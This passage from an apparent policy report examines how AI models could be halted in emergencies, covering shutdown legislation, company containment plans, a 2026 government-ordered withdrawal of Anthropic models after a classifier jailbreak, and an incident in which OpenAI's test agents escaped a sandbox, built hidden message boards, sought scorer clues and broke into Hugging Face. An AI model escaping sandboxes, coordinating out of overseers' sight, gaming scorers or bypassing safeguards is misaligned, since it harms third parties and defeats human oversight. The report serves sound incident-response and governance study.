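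The exercises had four stated aims. Two concerned information sharing and what government, industry and foreign partners need when they work together. The finished playbook closely reflects these, offering voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI-related security incidents and weaknesses. The other two aims, to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident and to find faults in their response plans, are harder to see in the playbook. CISA's release notice describes help with collaboration and sharing, and leaves each company to contain the damage in its own way.

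Sharing information was itself a difficult problem. Lucas, who appears to have taken part in one of the exercises, praised CISA in his undated blog post *Thoughts* for running it well and wanted more of them. But he considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. A group like the JCDC brings companies together with their customers, suppliers and competitors. The Justice and Defense Departments have different jobs, and a company may be happy to tell one something it would rather keep from the other. Lucas suspected that companies already had enough channels but stayed quiet because sharing seemed riskier. He wanted much more specific rules about who tells what to whom, and found it hard to imagine a single protocol for broadcasting to everybody.

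A halt order avoids some of this difficulty because it can be short. The host needs to know which model and versions to stop, by when, and whether the order is genuine. It doesn't need the hospital's emails or a description of the attack. The difficulty returns if the host wants a reason before switching off a product its customers have paid for. The companies could agree in advance that a verified order from a named person is enough to stop the model for, say, 24 hours, and that the developer must give its reasons before asking for a longer halt.

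Lucas also doubted that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents. He sees AI as a technique that banks, hospitals and security teams will each adopt, and thinks their existing arrangements are robust enough to adapt. The June scenario supports his view, since an email agent that hackers have fooled needs much the same treatment as any other broken defence. His argument is weaker for a frontier model that thousands of unrelated businesses use at once. A hospital's procedures cover its own systems and don't help a developer get a model switched off at five cloud companies.

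CISA's accounts of the two exercises and its notice for the playbook mention no order to take a model out of service, no sequence for hosts to follow and no criteria for a restart. The playbook is entirely voluntary, so it also gives nobody the authority to order a halt. It was reasonable for a cybersecurity agency to write such a document in 2024, when the obvious threat was hackers attacking AI systems.

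CISA doesn't seem to have tested or revised the playbook since its release. In September 2025 the agency's page on the exercises still listed only the two from 2024, and still said that CISA "will" write the playbook, which had been published eight months earlier. CISA may have done further work in private, but companies that wanted to use the playbook in an emergency would have no public evidence that anyone had checked it against the AI systems of 2026.

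### Channels for passing a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is in some ways a better starting point for a joint plan, because the companies signed it themselves. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include several leading developers and the three largest cloud companies, which together could carry out much of a halt. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm.

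The information that members can share about capabilities of concern is similar to the notice in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If one member found that its model could break into a water company's control network, it could use the agreement to warn the other five, which would decide for themselves how to respond. For a halt, the companies would need to add a request to stop and a promise about how fast each would answer it. They would also need an arrangement with developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and the Chinese companies.

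After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) reports that the next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, which office would receive messages or how soon it would have to reply.

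A message across this channel would be useful only if the officials who received it could get a company to act. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines the Chinese side of that problem. China's leaders have called on the country to prepare for AI emergencies, but concrete mechanisms for prevention and early warning were still being developed. The paper recommends borrowing from frontier developers' safety policies, which call for testing models for dangerous abilities before release and preparing stricter measures for each higher level of risk. It finds that these policies closely fit the early phases of China's emergency framework. The two countries might therefore find it easier to agree on warning signs than on what to do once a model is causing harm. A first version of the channel could be limited to warnings, with a regular test call to confirm that someone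 answers.

### Rehearsals inside the companies

Some developers also hold their own exercises. In October 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through" a range of possible scenarios, and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which reproduces the statement, says that Anthropic and other developers are making similar preparations. In the scenarios, an AI system that nobody controls damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies.

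OpenAI's wording suggests a tabletop exercise. The statement mentions neither hosts nor customers, and gives no sign that anyone revoked a key or shut down a server. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A tabletop discussion would be unlikely to uncover that kind of failure. Tom's Hardware gives no details, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

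NVIDIA has committed in writing to safety drills, a firmer promise than most developers have made. But a drill can mean anything from an hour's discussion to a real shutdown. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published results from any drill, which would show how long its staff took and what went wrong.

Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that one focus of the scenarios is how to educate Congress after a major incident. The planners expect that Congress would probably try to slow or stop AI development, and that it would find this difficult. Companies have good reason to prepare for this, since confused lawmakers might order something useless or harmful. But these exercises could make staff better at briefing Congress without teaching them how to shut down an agent.

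RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, runs a more elaborate version called the Day After AGI exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players act out a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior US officials, and recommend how the government should respond to a development in AI.

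An exercise like this can help test one part of a joint plan, the halt authority. It might reveal that two departments each believe they have the power to order a shutdown, or that neither does. But the meeting ends with a recommendation, so to test the rest of the plan, someone would have to turn that recommendation into an order, send it to the developer and the hosts, and measure how long the model kept answering requests. The two kinds of exercise could be combined, with officials making the decision in the morning and engineers carrying it out on duplicate systems in the afternoon.

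As of early October 2026, no group of companies appears to have rehearsed stopping a model together. Neither the developers nor the national AI institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, seem to have announced such an exercise.

### Plans that outsiders can read

Companies don't have to publish their emergency plans, and most have published very little. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, assessed whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published containment plans. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a containment plan as a protocol that a company writes beforehand and activates when it detects a model trying to get round human control. It specifies which access rights to withdraw, who may go on working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut it down completely. According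 to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, Guidelight found that few of the top developers had published one.

OpenAI received the highest mark, 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta came last. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of the assessment, explains that OpenAI earned its mark largely because it had suspended or stopped some of its own work several times after safety incidents and had described what it needed to do before restarting, though it had no formal public plan for the next incident. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the better mark to what OpenAI disclosed after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

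The marks should therefore be read with some care, because Guidelight used only public material. A company that has had a serious accident and explained its response will have more to show than one that has had no accident or has kept quiet about one. Assodigitale notes that the assessment doesn't claim that companies without public documents lack internal measures.

The companies' replies leave much unanswered. OpenAI said it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending work, limiting deployment or taking the model offline, and has used it. Google said the assessment didn't reflect all its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI's answer is the most informative, but it describes a process inside one company. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own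 cloud, and OpenAI didn't explain what taking a model offline would mean there.

Earlier assessments had found similar gaps. In *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public plans from Anthropic or OpenAI for keeping control of models that might work against their developers. Anthropic had publicly promised to write a detailed safety case once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, and OpenAI had promised to require stronger safeguards before making wide internal use of a model with high cyber abilities. These promises set conditions for going ahead with a model but don't specify who would stop it if the safeguards failed.

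Anthropic's low mark from Guidelight is surprising because the company does well in broader comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, and Anthropic came first with 34%, against a median of 18%. It also had the highest overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and came first again in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These comparisons give credit for research, governance and testing before release, so a company can score well but have published little about what it would do in the first hour after losing control of a model. Even so, no company received more than a C− for existential safety in the 2026 index.

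Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague, besides the commercial ones that Mengesha describes. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, argues that a company could be sued for deceptive advertising if it breaks a very specific public promise. A developer that promised to withdraw a model from every host within an hour, and took three, would give its critics evidence for such a lawsuit. It could reduce this risk by giving the full plan to its hosts and a regulator, and publishing only the parts that customers need.

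Inc. Russia reports that California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to build and maintain the technical means for an emergency shutdown. If that duty falls only on developers, a company might comply by building a switch that stops its own servers while copies of its model keep running at cloud companies.

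## The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its two newest models, Anthropic switched them off for all customers because the US government had ordered it to keep them from foreigners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. There was no agreed procedure for such a halt, so officials and executives settled most of it by phone in an afternoon.

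Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so it offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

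### Distrust before the launch

A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials the launch date several times and heard no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims that it had explicit approval.

Officials had other grievances, however. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a reprinted Washington Post report, says that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more already had it. Officials waited days for the names and found among them a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. By then the Defense Department, the CIA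 and the National Security Agency (NSA) were pushing for export controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that such suspicions were part of the reason for the June order.

The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials were therefore weighing a halt before anyone had found a weakness in Fable. If the trigger for a halt had been agreed in advance, they would have had to state which of these reasons was enough to justify one.

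### 12 June, hour by hour

The warning came from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable when they found a jailbreak that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack, and they promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

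Herrera and Nolan attribute this version to sources familiar with Amazon. A source in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico report, says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The accounts of Friday differ more sharply. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first tried to reach Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, around noon, and that he joined them about 75 minutes later. Officials say they initially heard that he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic says this is false.

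The government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller didn't describe, according to an Anthropic source cited by Axios. Amodei took part in three calls with officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that they had misunderstood the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, says that Amodei refused to cooperate, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

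Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a government licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and telephoned Lutnick that evening. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

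Access ended about four hours and forty minutes after the letter, roughly three times the government's reported 90-minute limit. Anthropic's controls probably worked faster than that, since the company also spent part of the evening working out what the order required and arguing about it. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, ties the limit to the letter itself, which doesn't fit these times well.

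The wait for Amodei shows why a joint plan needs deputies whom the other side will accept. Anthropic offered other senior executives while he was unavailable, according to the person close to the company, but officials still waited for him. If an AI agent had been attacking a bank at the time, the wait of an hour and a quarter could have mattered more than anything the engineers did later.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

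US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but that would have left foreigners inside the country with access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A payment card and an email address don't establish citizenship, and Anthropic would have had even less information about people using a deployer's app.

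An imperfect check would still have left many violations. If 50 million foreigners had tried to use Fable and a hurried check had caught 99% of them, Anthropic would still have served 500,000 people without a licence. A company threatened with criminal penalties for such violations will cut off everybody.

### What customers could fall back on

In a public statement that night, Anthropic told customers that it was disabling both models, that its other models would keep working, and that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible. It apologised for the disruption. The statement included no date for the models' return and no instructions for cloud companies or deployers.

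The halt did reach the cloud hosts. Anthropic later restored Fable on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Anthropic did not explain in either of its two posts how it passed the order to these hosts on 12 June, how long each took, or whether anyone confirmed that their copies had stopped. Those details would have been the most useful part of an after-action review, because a joint plan has to get these steps right.

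The main fallback was an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Spokesman-Review describes Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who had been building his company's software with Fable. He had found it far better than other models at some long reasoning tasks. He used alternatives and expected the loss to slow his business but not stop it.

Most customers were probably in a similar position, because Fable was only three days old and whatever they had used the week before still worked. The withdrawal was therefore an easy test of how well businesses cope without a model. The same halt would be harder for hospitals that had used a model for a year, because many of them would have dismantled their older arrangements.

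Users in cyber defence had more to lose. The order was meant to protect computer systems from attack, but it also took a tool away from people defending them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden removal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers held virtual meetings with officials over the weekend and reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. One official complained to the Washington Post that the government had asked for the engineers on Friday morning. The official took the delay as a sign that Anthropic did not see an emergency. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement.

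The administration published no restart criteria. An official told the Post that it would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had made Fable harder to jailbreak. Neither condition had a numerical threshold. Officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many security experts think that no developer can currently build such safeguards. If the accounts and the experts are right, Anthropic could not have met that condition.

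The government eventually accepted an imperfect fix, a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, had judged the company's first changes inadequate. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable's users now get answers to those requests from the weaker Opus 4.8.

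Access was restored in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the cloud companies were to follow. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

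The limited return of 26 June resembles the short list of essential customers that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It took two weeks to arrange. If Anthropic had already had a list of checked organisations, it could have asked on the first night for permission to keep serving them.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic presented all of this as voluntary, but it was not in a strong position to refuse after losing its best product for 18 days.

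### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic maintained that Amazon's technique was a narrow jailbreak, which gets a particular kind of answer and little else, rather than a universal one, which opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff ask AI models to do every day.

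Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had mentioned the finding of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code, so officials had some reason to feel that the company was playing the matter down.

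These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report did not reveal a new danger, though Anthropic ran them itself and had much at stake. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who agreed with the company and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, was the first signatory of a letter from cybersecurity experts and technology executives asking the government to reverse its decision.

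The government's case rests more on what the jailbreak implied than on what Amazon's researchers extracted. Fable's safeguards restrict a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public, and if a simple request got past the classifiers once, a better one might get further. An unnamed White House official said the NSA reviewed the findings and saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. An official also told Axios that other companies' models were below the level at which the administration saw a national security threat, which would explain why it did not act against GPT-5.5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

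The comparison with weaker models settles whether this jailbreak did harm, but not the broader worry about the next one. That worry already existed on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead, and Anthropic had said openly at the time that people would find jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft proposes four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because a plain request was enough. An agreed scale would have given both sides the same criteria to argue over on 12 June, though it would not have settled the dispute.

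Bove reports that the plan includes a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. This is one of the few efforts so far to coordinate a response between a developer and the three big cloud companies. In Anthropic's outline, the developer starts work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The outline doesn't specify when a host should stop serving the model or who could order it to.

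### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a specific export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. They suit an emergency because the department can send one without publishing it first.

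Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds that the letter relied on rules about foreign military intelligence, which the regulations tie to specific countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent for using those rules to require a licence for all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

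An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the more basic question of whether a developer exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The model's weights stay where they are, and only text crosses the border. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He noted that some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

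Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the administration's procedure before a House committee in July, saying that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

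The withdrawal order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's own policy. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary arrangements for advanced models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the withdrawal order meant that one company, Anthropic, needed a licence. An official accused Anthropic of ignoring the new voluntary testing scheme, but the executive order had given the government 60 days to design that scheme, and it wasn't finished.

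### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic objected to the process. It says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) proposes a statute for emergency shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the bill shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The official version (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July.

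The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Both developers and large cloud companies could meet that description. But the bill requires each company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", and a host might argue that the model it runs belongs to someone else. Congress could close this gap by requiring each company to be able to stop every copy it runs.

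Each company would have to be technically able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen, but could leave them out of the final rules. These measures include slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling one ability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. They closely match the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

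Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes interference with a shutdown order, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, and a model pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Fifteen days is far too long for a report to help with a halt, so the reports would serve the investigation afterwards.

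Once an incident has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this through an audit, the system's own data or an inspection. This would help prove that a halt had worked, which nobody appears to have done publicly in June.

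A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

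The bill would probably not have authorised the order of 12 June. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had died, the model had not resisted a shutdown, and no one has suggested that it was pursuing goals of its own. The discovery also came from testing, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion spares developers from reporting every alarming test result, but it could also exclude a serious accident. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers could dispute whether an evaluation still counts as structured testing once the agents have escaped.

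The bill has two other gaps. It doesn't specify when a company may resume work after an emergency order, so the parties could spend weeks negotiating, as they did in June. It also requires companies to have the controls but not to practise using them. A company could install a switch, show it to an inspector and discover during its first real emergency that two of its hosts had never received the software update that made it work. CISA must publish standards for shutdowns and could recommend drills in them, but the standards would be voluntary.

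### A British proposal with compulsory exercises

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does include exercises. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would add a clause, known as NC12, allowing regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running there. Its sponsor is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and his co-sponsors include Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

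If ministers made such regulations, data centre operators would need the equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the order. They would have to hold regular exercises to make sure an order "can be received safely and implemented". Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
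| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of State |
| Who must obey | Companies with large revenues from costly models | Data centre operators |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already occurred | Reasonable belief that AI has helped compromise an important network and poses a catastrophic risk |
| Exercises | None required | Regular |
| Conditions for restarting | None | Incident report and measures against a repeat |
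| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Review by a court | Federal appeals court | High Court, for enforcement action, with possible compensation |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offence |
| Stage reached | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Not yet considered by the Commons on 3 June 2026 |

NC12 is closer to a joint plan than the American bill, since it includes a channel, exercises and restart criteria. It places the duty on the people who run the machines, who may know little about which models their customers are running and may have to switch off unrelated services to be sure of stopping the right one. An exercise would reveal that problem with little disruption. The clause does not mention developers taking part in the exercises, and without them a data centre could practise receiving an order but not working out which copies to stop.

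A British power over data centres would also do little about a model running in Virginia. Britain could stop the part of the service that runs within the country, but requests from British users might then go to machines elsewhere.

### Who should be able to order a halt

Besides the House bill, there is a Senate bill called the AI Emergency Button Act. The administration has preferred voluntary promises, such as September's White House accord. The accord's outside auditors can warn that a model is dangerous, but someone must still have the power to stop it.

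One reason to leave that power with the developer is that it knows its own model best. Anthropic knew Fable's safeguards better than anyone and quickly recognised that weaker models could do what Amazon had shown. But it was also worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has a strong financial incentive to believe that its new product is safe. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw.

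The government can weigh dangers that a company would prefer to overlook, and voters can hold it to account. But the June order shows how such a power can go wrong. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, gave the company only verbal evidence and kept the letter private. Some observers suspected that the order was a punishment, though Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Even if the motive was purely national security, rivals learned that the government could withdraw a product in an afternoon. One person told Axios that, as a result, "companies will not screw with the White House". Developers may become more careful about safety, or only about staying on good terms with the administration.

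Hosts are a less obvious candidate. Amazon could withdraw Fable from its own cloud, but not from Google's or Microsoft's. It was also an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to the government, so people could question its motives whatever it did. The episode suggests that a host is in a good position to raise an alarm, but not to decide for everyone else.

A short automatic hold would have avoided some of the conflict. If Anthropic and the government had agreed in advance that a verified warning from a host would suspend the disputed ability for 24 hours, engineers could have spent Friday testing Amazon's technique on other models instead of waiting for their chief executive to finish a telephone call. The government would have had its pause at 2.30 p.m., leaving Anthropic until Saturday to show that the danger was small. The hold would need to expire unless officials produced evidence, or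 they could use it to stop any model they disliked.

Customers would still need protection. The House bill asks regulators to consider backups and requires companies to notify users once an order has arrived, which is late for a business with no alternative. After the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. Such controls might let an American company keep using a model during a similar order, but they wouldn't help a customer in Canada.

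Foreign customers may instead decide to depend less on American models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, warned that restrictions would leave the United States behind. The effect of restrictions on trust is hard to measure from one case that lasted 18 days. But if a halt destroys confidence in hosted models, users could move to open-weight ones, which are much harder to halt.

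## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. For a week after Hugging Face shut them out, neither company realised that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face couldn't identify the intruder, and OpenAI was still running the agents on its own computers. When the US government ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, everyone involved at least knew which models to stop.

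OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a second account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. Both sides agreed to leave OpenAI's response to the incident out of the study. Information about that response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

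### How a test became an attack

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards on.

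Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some reached the internet through flaws in an internal software package store that OpenAI let them use. They also used the store as a message board. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

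The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer would judge them. If so, a monitor built to catch stolen answers might have missed much of this activity.

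### The warnings before the attack

In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and OpenAI made the wrong decision even though it had detected the problem and traced its source.

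The agents continued for another week, until their traffic crashed the store late on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline that day, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though the responders of 27 June had identified it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board at this point. That may have been a side effect of the rebuild, which erased everything in the store.

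OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The repair seemed to have worked, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store had failed the day before. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the new store came online, an attempt succeeded. By that afternoon the agents had built a new message board using a different method.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but its criteria for restarting apparently didn't require evidence that the agents couldn't find another. It then launched tens of thousands of agents at once. A staged release would have helped, even though no customer was involved. OpenAI could have run fifty agents for two days with people watching the store, and expanded the test only if none got out.

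### From the attack to the link

The timeline below starts when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users.

| Time | Event | Delay that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first data from Hugging Face | Detecting, by Hugging Face: about two days |
| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | Tracing: a week until anyone knows the source |
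| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly | Telling: a day until OpenAI gets in touch |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | Tracing: three days |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reaches OpenAI about its own systems | Tracing and deciding: 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym | Executing: into the next day |
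| Monday 20 July | The companies discover that they share an incident, and OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely | Telling the public: one day |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Executing: two days |
| Thursday 23 July | OpenAI's staff report the research model's whole family shut down | Confirming: six days |
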